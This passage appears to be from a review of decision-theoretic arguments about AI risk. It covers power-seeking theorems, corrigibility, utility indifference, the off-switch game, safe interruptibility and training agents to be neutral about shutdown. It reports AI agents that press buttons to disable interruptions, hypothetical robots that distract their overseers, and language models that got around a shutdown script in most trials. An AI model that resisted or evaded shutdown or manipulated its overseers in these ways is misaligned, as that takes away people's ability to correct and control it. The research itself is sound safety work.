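Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) answered by proving that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated plans, even under uncertainty, as long as its preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. The agent compares whole plans instead of single trades. It sets aside plans that are strictly worse than others, and it never switches to a plan strictly worse than an earlier option. The friends lose out because they refuse every trade between toppings that they cannot jointly rank. An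 agent that compared plans could choose the better mix of toppings from the start.

Petersen also considered whether such an agent would gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. A mule that cannot compare hay with water has to walk towards one of them. If it walks towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but this does not show that the mule prefers hay, because it could just as well have gone to the water. The argument is less straightforward when an agent faces choices it had never imagined. Petersen proved that, in such cases without chance events, completion occurs only when new options appear, and the number of mutually incomparable options limits how much can occur. One critic objected that an agent that settles on a plan at the outset has done all the completing at the first step.

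These proofs refute the claim that every agent with incomplete preferences must waste something, but they give no reason to expect that training will produce agents that have incomplete preferences and waste nothing. Critics of Thornley and Petersen suggested that an agent with complete preferences would often be simpler and would not need to remember what it had turned down.

Philosophers are still working out how an agent with preferential gaps should gamble. Suppose that a coin toss decides which of two boxes gets the egg and which gets the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the first box. Both boxes offer the same chances of egg and album, so the extra dollar seems to make the first better. Yet whichever way the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the contents of the two boxes. Francis and Gustafsson's *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) argues that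 rationality requires preferring the first box.

### Whether every agent maximises something

Rohin Shah separately argued in 2018 that even if every capable agent maximises expected utility, we could infer nothing about its behaviour from this. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) illustrates the point with a creature that twitches on the ground. The creature maximises a utility function that gives 1 to whatever it does in each situation and 0 to everything else. It is also harmless, so maximising expected utility cannot be enough to make an agent dangerous.

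Shah's argument is compatible with Thornley's claim that some agents do not maximise expected utility. Shah allows the utility function to cover entire histories, so some utility function always fits the agent's behaviour. Thornley asks whether a utility function can represent an agent's preferences between given options, such as the egg and the album.

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo looked for a definition that would make the claim informative. Suppose an agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If it cares about entire histories, it may have wanted a round trip. If it cares only about the state of the world at each moment, the trip looks wasteful, but no theorem requires agents to care only about such states. That restriction would also exclude reasonable goals,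 such as writing a book that somebody reads every year for a thousand years. The agent also never returns to exactly the same state, because it now remembers the journey.

Grace accepts that any behaviour is logically possible for a utility maximiser, but argues that pressure towards coherence still makes some behaviour more likely. An agent can be internally incoherent even if an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour. In one of her examples, an assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then saves $1 a week by agreeing that the owner will go only in the evenings. The assistant might have wanted exactly this sequence. But if it wants a good membership and more money, it has spent an extra dollar a week on classes that its owner cannot attend. The assistant then has a reason to change its behaviour,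 and its designers have a reason to correct it. Competitors that waste less would also have an advantage over it.

Grace expects such changes to make agents pursue their original aims more effectively, and thinks they would rarely produce agents that value anything like twitching. She does not know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and notes that humans have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years. Her argument also applies only to systems that already have something like preferences.

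In a later exchange about Shah's post, one critic argued that training rewards results and so would eliminate agents that like going in circles. Another commenter replied that this is a good argument about how people train AI, and that the case for AI risk needs it because its conclusion does not follow from the theorems.

### Who changed position

Wentworth's reversal is the clearest change of mind on record, and it came from an informal argument rather than a new theorem. He returned to the subject after more than a year, when a contest entry by Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to make AI systems accept shutdown. Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions he had used but stood by his general conclusion. Yudkowsky conceded nothing in his exchange with Thornley.

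Shah wrote that his post would have been extremely useful to him two years earlier, and that others had told him it helped them. He later thought it more likely that powerful AI systems would pursue goals, because reinforcement learning with large neural networks had started to look more promising as a way to build such systems.

The dispute also led Thornley to develop his shutdown proposal further, and Petersen wrote the proofs about incomplete preferences partly to defend the proposal against Wentworth and Lorell's argument.

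## Whether most goals lead to power-seeking

An agent that maximises expected utility could have almost any goal, so the argument that such agents are dangerous also depends on the claim that most goals would lead a capable agent to the same troubling behaviour. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that almost any agent will get more of what it wants if it stays switched on, keeps its goals from changing, and gathers resources and information. For example, a robot cannot fetch coffee after somebody has switched it off. Bostrom called this idea instrumental convergence, and later writers often summarise it as the claim that AI agents will tend to seek power.

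In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis. One is that some things, such as money, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. The other is that intelligent agents will therefore pursue those things. The second is harder to establish, because agents usually have several goals at once. For example, Thorstad has many uses for money, but he doesn't rob banks because he also cares about other people and the law.

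### Counting the goals

Alex Turner looked for a proof partly because one of his methods worked and he did not know why. The method penalised an agent for changing its ability to achieve randomly generated goals. Agents under this penalty also avoided other damage, such as pushing a box into a corner where it would be stuck permanently. Turner told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, that he wrote his next paper to find out what about the structure of the world caused this.

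Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. (The version they published in 2021 is much broader than the first.) The power of a state s is

(1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

where the average runs over a range of reward functions. V\*(s) is the best return the agent can get from s, and R(s) is the reward of s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward.

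Suppose a robot in a hallway can go left into the study, go right to a landing that leads to the kitchen and the garden, or switch itself off. The study, the kitchen, the garden and being off are end states, which the robot never leaves. If the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1, the study and being off each have a power of 1/2. The landing has a power of 2/3, because the robot can choose the better of two end states from there, and the larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3.

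These figures depend on how the rewards are drawn. To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues count permutations, assigning any four different rewards to the four end states in all 24 possible ways. If the robot's only goal is to maximize its average reward in the long run, it should go to the end state with the highest reward.

| State with the highest reward | Permutations | Best first move |
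|---|---|---|
| Study | 6 | Left |
| Kitchen | 6 | Right |
| Garden | 6 | Right |
| Off | 6 | Switch off |

Going right is best in 12 of the 24 cases, going left in 6, and switching off in 6. The robot therefore avoids shutdown in 18 cases.

The general proof swaps rewards instead of counting them. If a permutation makes left better than right, exchanging the rewards of the study and the kitchen makes right better than left. Different permutations stay different after the exchange, so right must be better at least as often as left. The exchange works because the right-hand side contains a copy of the left-hand side, with the kitchen in place of the study. The right-hand side also has the garden as an extra option, so right is better more often.

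The theorem applies when the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another. At least as many permutations of any reward function then favour the first action as favour the second. For an agent that discounts later rewards, the copy has to match step by step. The robot's two routes don't match in this way, because the kitchen is one step further away than the study. A very impatient robot would look only at the next state and choose the study, the landing and off equally often. For an agent that cares about its long-run average reward, only the places where it could end up have to match. Being off is usually one such place among many, so the best policy avoids it for most permutations.

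Here, "most" means most permutations of a reward function, with each permutation weighted equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people are more likely to write some reward functions than others, and that designers usually try to write good ones. They also say their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. But they conjecture that optimal policies for patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents.

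### What counts as a different outcome

In a forum discussion with Turner, one critic described an environment in which staying in the most powerful position is usually a mistake. An agent can stay in a lobby forever or enter one of four rooms that it can never leave. The agent has the most power in the lobby, because every option is still open there. But each of the five places is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent should leave the lobby in four cases out of five. Turner agreed that an earlier version of the paper had worded its claim badly. The theorem about where agents end up gives the right answer here, since there are four rooms and only one lobby. The published paper includes its own example in which the action that leads to more power is best only a third of the time.

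The critic's other example is more damaging. It adds a log to the environment that records every action the agent chooses, even after the agent can no longer influence anything else. Nothing else about the world changes, but every sequence of actions now leads to a different state. If the hallway robot presses one of three buttons at each of ten steps, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible logs, and each button comes first in exactly a third of them. Switching off is now the best first move as often as going left or going right, and every state has the same power.

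Turner accepted the criticism but still expected agents with realistic goals to avoid shutdown, because the goals people would give an AI depend on the world and seldom on a log of its actions. The critic agreed with that expectation, but argued that the reason must then be that simple goals are more likely than complicated ones. This is an assumption about which goals agents will have, and it cannot be derived by counting permutations.

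Thorstad makes the opposite change to the environment by replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and which it can never leave. If the hallway robot's off state becomes 97 dream states, there are 100 end states, and Dreamland contains the best one in 97% of permutations. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would go to Dreamland.

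If that is right, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. Thorstad thinks it more plausible that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much the same and value them alike. But then the number of states in a region is weak evidence of whether an agent will want to go there, and the result about shutdown depended on that number. A defender could answer that the differences between kitchens and gardens matter for real goals, while differences in the number of sheep do not. This is reasonable, but it again assumes something about which goals are likely.

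### Optimal policies and capable agents

Richard Ngo objected to studying optimal policies at all. In an online exchange with Turner, he argued that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and take infinite computation to find. Such a policy resembles a cheat sheet that lists the right answer for every situation, which Ngo considered a different phenomenon from skill. He gave the example of human evolution. A human with the best possible brain for reproducing would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, but we learn nothing from this about how actual humans behave.

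Turner replied that developers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy. Ngo answered that almost none of these convergence proofs apply to neural networks. The Q-learning proof that Zhang checked in Lean does not apply to them either. Turner's better argument was that we can sometimes predict what a very capable agent will not do. He could not guess how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he was confident that Kasparov would not let him win in two moves. If people can see that being switched off is a poor way to achieve most goals, a superintelligent agent can see it too.

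This reply assumes that the agent has the kind of goals the theorem covers. Ngo doubted this, because neural networks might be good at learning rules of conduct but bad at learning to plan for distant outcomes. In that case, training on almost any reward function could produce agents that do well without ever seeking power.

### Agents that can be retargeted

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the argument depends on whether people can redirect an agent's decisions by changing its settings, such as the rewards, rather than on whether the agent is optimal. Suppose that each setting under which the agent chooses an outcome from set A can be rearranged into n different settings under which it chooses from set B, and that no two starting settings can produce the same one of these. Then at least n times as many settings lead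 to B as lead to A.

Their example is a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man with three outcomes. Pac-Man can go left and die to a ghost, or go right and reach a cherry or an apple. If the outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, an agent that picks the most valuable one survives in four of the six possible orders, and so does an agent that picks the least valuable. An agent that picks at random survives two times in three. But nobody can retarget an agent that always walks into the ghost whatever the values are, so the theorem does not apply to it.

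What the settings control also matters. In another game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five possible moves, including climbing down a ladder. Suppose the other four are fatal. An agent that chooses its first move by the reward for the move itself will choose a fatal one under about four-fifths of the possible rewards. An agent that chooses by where it will end up will usually climb down the ladder and survive.

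Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training methods are easier to retarget. DQN, a well-known reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, whatever the rewards. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores far more thoroughly, can probably learn to leave or to stay, depending on the rewards. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that once reinforcement learning is good enough, most reward functions will produce agents that seek power in the real world. But developers also want an agent they can retarget, so that they can point it at their own goals. The theorem is about how many settings lead to power-seeking, and developers will use only a few of the possible settings.

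### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to account for the effect of training. They consider every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, and assume that the agent learns one of these at random. The agent then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on.

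One proof concerns an agent that can either shut down or carry on in a situation it never met in training. The agent carries on under at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions that fit its behaviour in training, where n is the number of states it could reach and keep returning to. With nine such states, it avoids shutdown under at least 90% of those reward functions. The proof swaps the reward for shutting down, which the agent gets once, with the reward for one of those states, which it can collect repeatedly. If the agent preferred to shut down before the swap, it prefers to carry on afterwards. Training never visited any of the states involved, so the reward function fits the agent's past behaviour equally well after the swap.

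The proof also requires that no reward is negative and that the agent is patient enough to value the repeated visits more than one immediate visit. If the state is three moves away and the agent can stay there, the discount factor γ has to be above about 0.62.

The result depends most on the assumption that the agent's goal is chosen at random. Under this assumption, training teaches the agent nothing about situations it has not met. An agent that had obeyed every shutdown request in training would be no more likely than any other agent to obey one in a new situation. Krakovna and Kramar's own example suggests that real training works differently. In the game CoinRun, agents that had always found a coin at the end of the level later ran to the end even when the coin was elsewhere. They had learned the wrong goal, but it was a simple one that carried over from training, unlike a random set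 of rewards for unfamiliar states. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal among the assumptions they would like others to relax.

### What a count says about one agent

Thorstad objects to all such counts of permuted goals because an agent acts on the goals it has, not on those it would have if someone shuffled them. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her, but this gives us no reason to think that he nearly became a robber. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, helping her comes first in only a quarter of the permutations, but he is no more dangerous than before. Thorstad expects a superintelligent agent to be in a similar position, even if its training was imperfect.

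He also argues that the theorem supports the wrong premise. The argument for catastrophe requires that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. A proof that agents avoid shutdown helps with a later step, by explaining why people could not simply turn off an agent already trying to do this. The theorem's definition of power does not supply the missing premise, because even an agent that only wanted to save the whales would want to be in a better position to achieve its goal.

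The philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But according to Thorstad, Gallow denies that this would lead them to disempower people, since a world with fewer agents to deal with may offer fewer options. Gallow also points out that some definitions of power guarantee that it is useful, which makes the claim that agents will want power true but uninteresting.

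Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the claim that most goals lead to power-seeking against Gallow and an earlier paper by Thorstad, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney assumes that an agent maximises expected utility, but doubts the arguments that capable agents must do so. The agent's utilities are drawn at random in a way that treats all outcomes alike, which represents our ignorance of its goals rather than how training produces them. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries over outcomes, and Tarsney proves a different result for each of three meanings of "wider".

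| What the more powerful position offers | How a random agent chooses between the two |
|---|---|
| Every lottery that the other offers, and at least one more | It is more likely to choose the powerful position |
| From any lottery that the other offers, a small shift of probability towards any outcome | It chooses the powerful position with probability one |
| A copy of the other's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and at least one more | It is at least as likely to choose the powerful position, but not always more likely |

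The last row is closest to Turner's theorem, and an example shows why the result is weak. Going up gives outcomes X, Y and Z with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice of two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the labels X and Y, going down offers everything that going up does, plus an extra lottery. Compared with going up, both lotteries only move probability from X to Y, so the agent goes down exactly when it prefers Y to X, which is half the time. The extra lottery is useful only to agents that would have gone down without it.

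Tarsney argues that the first two results cover survival and free information fairly well. An agent that survives can usually still bring about whatever would have happened without it, and an agent with new information can always ignore it. The case for money or computing power relies on more idealised assumptions. Most real choices open some options and close others, so without knowing an agent's goals, we often cannot say which of two positions gives it more power. Tarsney concludes that the claim that most goals lead to power-seeking is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

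This defence also explains why the default might matter even though developers don't choose goals at random. If most goals favour power, developers have to be confident that training has removed this tendency from a system before they release it. Tarsney is unsure how hard that will be. Thorstad's objection is strongest if training reliably gives agents roughly the right values, but none of the theorems shows whether it does. If training is unreliable, it matters more how many goals favour power.

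### Turner's change of mind

In 2021, Turner told the AXRP podcast that very few objectives would lead a maximising AI to a non-catastrophic outcome, and that maximising an objective was probably the wrong way to think about designing a safe AI. He said this view relied on the power-seeking paper.

Turner, who regretted ignoring Ngo, later added a note to their exchange saying that Ngo had been "very right" to call it misguided to think about optimal policies at all. By then Turner had published an essay called "Reward is not the optimization target". According to Turner and Tadepalli's summary of the essay, rewards adjust a network's parameters during training, but this does not ensure that the network will try to get reward in new situations. A theorem about agents that maximise their reward function may therefore not describe agents trained with that function.

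On his website, Turner writes that the first power-seeking paper makes this mistake very strongly and the second less strongly. He calls the focus on optimal policies misleading for alignment and has added disclaimers to the first paper. He hesitated to share the second paper because he thought it might encourage the usual worries about utility maximisers, which he had come to see as subtly misguided.

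He still defends much of the work. He is proud of the first paper and thinks it was well written within its scope. He believes the second might apply to realistic agents, and recommends it over the first for explaining power-seeking to machine learning researchers. In his view, the theorems are informative about agents that choose between options by their results, such as how many diamonds or paperclips each would produce. The relevant goals are then the ones an agent uses internally when it plans.

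By September 2024, he had also become less pessimistic about the technical problem of alignment. He has written that there is no good evidence that future language models will threaten humanity's existence without anyone directing them towards a large-scale task. He worries more about people who do direct them, including governments that misuse AI, and about competitive pressure to hand economic decisions to machines.

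### The wider argument and trained systems

According to Thorstad, researchers turned to theorems because informal arguments for power-seeking had failed to persuade many people. Most of the later theorems build on Turner's model and use its way of counting. The wider case for AI risk depends on it much less. Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that power is useful for achieving objectives almost by definition. Carlsmith grants that developers may find it easy to train systems not to seek power, since they would be trying to and evolution was not. But he still expects incentives to seek power to appear by default in systems that plan strategically and have the wrong objectives. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), whose first author is Ngo, also argues that many goals give an agent reasons to seek power. Ngo evidently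 thought this claim could be defended without a theory of optimal policies.

The trained systems that these writers discuss provide little evidence either way. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to collect keys when it should have used them to open chests, and another that chopped down trees so fast that it destroyed the forest. Both had learned goals that their designers did not intend, but neither tried to gain power over people. Thorstad argues that no known case of this kind comes close to what the argument for catastrophe requires. He also asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a chatbot's answer about an imaginary situation is weak evidence of what a more capable agent would do if it could act.

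Turner and Tadepalli also predicted that simple systems would behave harmlessly. They wrote in 2022 that the agents of the time were safe because they could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes. A more capable model that resisted shutdown would not confirm the theorem either, because it might have learned the behaviour from human writing or from training that rewarded it for finishing its tasks.

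## Agents that accept being switched off

If most goals give a capable agent a reason to avoid shutdown, developers need a design that removes that reason. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues looked for one in *Corrigibility* (2015). They called an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Such an agent lets people alter it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, and repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. It also preserves people's control over any new systems it builds.

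They concentrated on a simple case, a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a normal utility function, which may contain mistakes, and a second one that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent:

1. shuts down if someone presses the button
2. has no reason to prevent a press
3. has no reason to cause one
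4. builds other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands
5. otherwise pursues its normal goal.

Suppose a factory robot expects a utility of 10 from a day's work, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. For a cost of 1, it can distract the programmers, which cuts the chance to 10%, or alarm them, which raises it to 90%. If shutting down is worth c, its choices are worth:

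- Ordinary work: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c
- Distracting the programmers: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c
- Alarming them: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c

The robot distracts them if c is below 7.75 and alarms them if c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues proved that such thresholds exist for any action that carries a penalty and changes the chance of a press. Both thresholds approach 10 as the penalty shrinks.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes deliberately exceeding the upper threshold. An AI that wants to be shut down would press its own shutdown button if it escaped human control, instead of harming anyone. Soares and colleagues had worried that an agent unable to reach the button might do harm so that people would press it. Goldstein thinks this problem is less serious than it looks.

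### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong's method, utility indifference, adjusts the value of shutdown automatically. If someone presses the button, the agent receives a correction equal to

(expected normal utility without a press) − (expected shutdown utility after a press)

Both terms in the correction depend on the agent's first action, and the correction makes a press of the shutdown button exactly as good for the agent as no press. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down when it should and would not give up even a little utility just to change the chance of a press.

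The agent also would not make even a small effort to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines stop on command takes slightly more effort. If they fail to stop, the shutdown utility falls, but the correction makes up the whole loss, so the agent leaves the feature out. The agent therefore fails the fourth requirement. *Human Control* (2023) later treated an agent's decision to obey and the shutdown itself as separate events, which helps describe cases like this.

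In another failure, a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the correction would give the agent 10 after tails too. Building the arm is therefore worth 10. Such an agent might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever it lost.

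Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypotheticals might fix the coin problem, but they thought the machinery problem was harder. They did not prove that every combination of the two utility functions must fail. They used the button only as a small model of correction in general, and did not expect anyone to install one.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley changed the problem by giving the robot the goal of benefiting a human without telling it exactly what the human wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

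Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0.

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Waiting for a human who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is rational, a robot that waits for the human's decision never does worse than one that acts immediately or switches itself off. This is because the human stops the robot only when the action would be bad. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

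If the human makes the wrong choice with probability p, waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.4 × p × 10 = 6 − 10p. Acting immediately is worth 2, so the robot defers only if p is below 0.4. If the human decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would ignore them. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

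A second theorem covers a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

σ² × (how steeply the human's approval rises with the action's value) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot)

A robot therefore has the most reason to defer when it is unsure and the human has good judgment. But if designers made the robot as unsure as possible, it would ask about everything and achieve little. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this problem gets worse when the robot has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same fine balance between too little uncertainty and too much.

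### When the robot is wrong about what it is learning

The theorem assumes that the robot has the right kind of uncertainty. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when it doesn't, using an example in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game. An action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code, so it believes that the action is worth either 2 or 54. It takes the action whatever the human says, because both values are better than 1. In 5% of all cases the human therefore gets −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No human strategy can make up for that, since no outcome is worth more than 2.

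Giving the human an off switch changes nothing, because the faulty robot expects no benefit from obeying it. If programmers hard-code obedience, the human can order the safe alternative and switch off any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can reach its goal by a route that avoids the switch, it takes that route and the losses return. In Carey's simple version of utility indifference, the faulty robot stays near the switch if avoiding it brings a small loss, and avoids it if doing so brings a small gain.

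A robot can also become too sure of itself by learning. Suppose the robot with the ±10 action studies people until it is 99% sure the action is good. If the human errs with probability p, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10p, so the robot waits only if the human errs less than 1% of the time. In general, this robot defers only to a human who is less likely to be wrong than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the problem of fully updated deference. Failing to defer does no harm if the robot has learned the right thing, but people want an off switch mainly for the cases where it has not.

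Soares and colleagues had raised a similar objection in 2015, before the off-switch game existed. They imagined an agent that is told to maximise people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. The agent would find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, then resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

Russell's group partly accepted these points. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges that the robot in its model gets information only from the human. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. The paper advises designers to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot will be hard to correct. It adds that even a robot that knew a person's preferences exactly might need an off switch, since the person might know something about the world the robot does not.

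In 2017, Milli and colleagues proposed a test for whether a robot's model of the human is wrong. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks whether its model would have predicted those orders. If not, it keeps obeying after the trial. Carey gave a counterexample in which the robot cannot tell two actions apart. It sees the human choose what looks like the same action every time, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and then always performs the worse of the two. If the better action was shutting down, the robot never shuts down after the trial. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), researchers disagreed about whether this aspect of the framework was desirable or a flaw.

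Carey wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the rest of the system has many mistakes. He thought the cooperative framework could describe such a system. The dispute is therefore more about how much of the robot must be correct for the off switch to work than about the theorem.

### Interruptions during learning

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines the narrower question of whether a robot with a correct reward function will learn to avoid interruptions if people sometimes have to interrupt it while it learns. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, someone shuts it down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. Going out therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to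 stay inside.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) calls an algorithm safely interruptible if, despite being interrupted, it ends up behaving as if it would never be interrupted again. The paper proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible, because it updates using its estimate for the best action in the next state. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, is not, because it uses its estimate for the action the agent actually takes next, so a bad action forced by an interruption affects what it learns.

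The proof that Sarsa fails uses an agent that can move back and forth between two rooms, earning 1 per step, or stay in the first room and earn 0.9 per step. With a discount factor of 0.5, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If people interrupt the agent at least half the time it is in the second room, and it earns nothing for the interrupted steps, moving is worth at most 1.75 to an agent that expects interruptions. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first room, where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning still values moving at 2. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. Its updates should use an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if the interruption forced a different one.

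Like other proofs about Q-learning, this one assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other and keeps trying every action. Interruptions can therefore become more and more likely but never certain. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker result for an ideal agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They did not know whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, could easily be made safe in this sense. This question matters more now because PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, is a policy-search method.

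Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested the idea in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. An agent on a small grid gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. On the way, it crosses a square that has a 50% chance of freezing it until the episode ends at 100 steps. The agent can prevent this by stepping on a button first. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the grid, the direct route scores 42 if the agent isn't frozen, and the route via the button scores 38. A frozen agent scores −100, so the direct route averages −29 and the agent has a strong incentive to press the button.

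Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms for a million steps each. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, learned to press a button that disabled the interruptions. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the button, as the theory predicted, but only after they had changed its code. When the agent tried to go left and an interruption forced the action "up" instead, Rainbow had to record "up", because otherwise it would have learned that going left often fails.

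### Thornley's theorems

Elliott Thornley, the critic of coherence arguments, proved in 2024 that the shutdown problem does not depend on any particular utility function. Thorstad (2026) explains the main theorem in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. It will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and it will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. For example, if carrying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 4, cutting the chance of a press from 50% to 10% raises its expected utility from 7 to 9.4.

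The proof assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and do not depend on which other options are available. It also assumes that the agent prefers higher chances of better outcomes, does not mind swapping equally good outcomes inside a gamble, and plans by reasoning backwards. Finally, it assumes that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

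Thornley's two other theorems concern agents capable enough to be useful. One shows that an agent that can tell better outcomes from worse ones well enough will often have a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed. The other shows that a patient enough agent will accept a loss now to influence whether the button is pressed later.

Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. For an AI, an urgent request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, as in the off-switch game. An agent that respects people's wishes might also dislike tampering with the button after they have asked it to stop. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike tampering. Thorstad replies that this training is necessary only if the agent would otherwise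 cause a catastrophe and ignore people's warnings, and the theorem does not show that it would.

### Training agents to ignore how long they run

Thornley's proposed solution gives up completeness. The agent has preferences between lives of the same length but not between lives of different lengths. In a five-step game, it prefers collecting three coins to collecting two. But it has a preferential gap between a two-step game and a five-step one, meaning that it prefers neither, and adding a coin to either doesn't change that.

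Thornley and several colleagues designed a reward function called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories) to train agents this way. The agent plays a series of short games on a grid, where it collects coins and can press a button that delays the end of the game. Its reward shrinks each time it repeats a game length within the series, so it does best by varying the length and collecting as many coins as it can in each game.

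Researchers score these agents on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, meaning how long it runs before shutdown, and is calculated as −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length). With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent picks each half the time, 0.47 if it picks one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always picks the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. According to Thorstad, the agents that Cullen, Thornley and others trained in 2026 came close to the maximum on both measures. Their paper also extends the work from gridworld agents to language models.

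Thorstad thinks the method sacrifices too much performance. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in the short game and 100 in the long one. An ordinary agent always delays the end and gets 100. A perfectly neutral agent gets 50.5 on average, but its usefulness score is still 1 because it is calculated without comparing games of different lengths. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins is closer to the usual meaning of usefulness.

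The gridworld results also don't show that an agent would leave a real shutdown button alone. That conclusion requires the further assumption that an agent with no preference between two trajectory lengths won't give anything up to make either one more likely.

### Shutdown requests to language models

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Giving that instruction priority over all others cut Grok 4's rate to 2%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then found that three leading models completely stopped resisting once the instructions explained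 how to comply. Unclear instructions therefore seem to account for much of the resistance.

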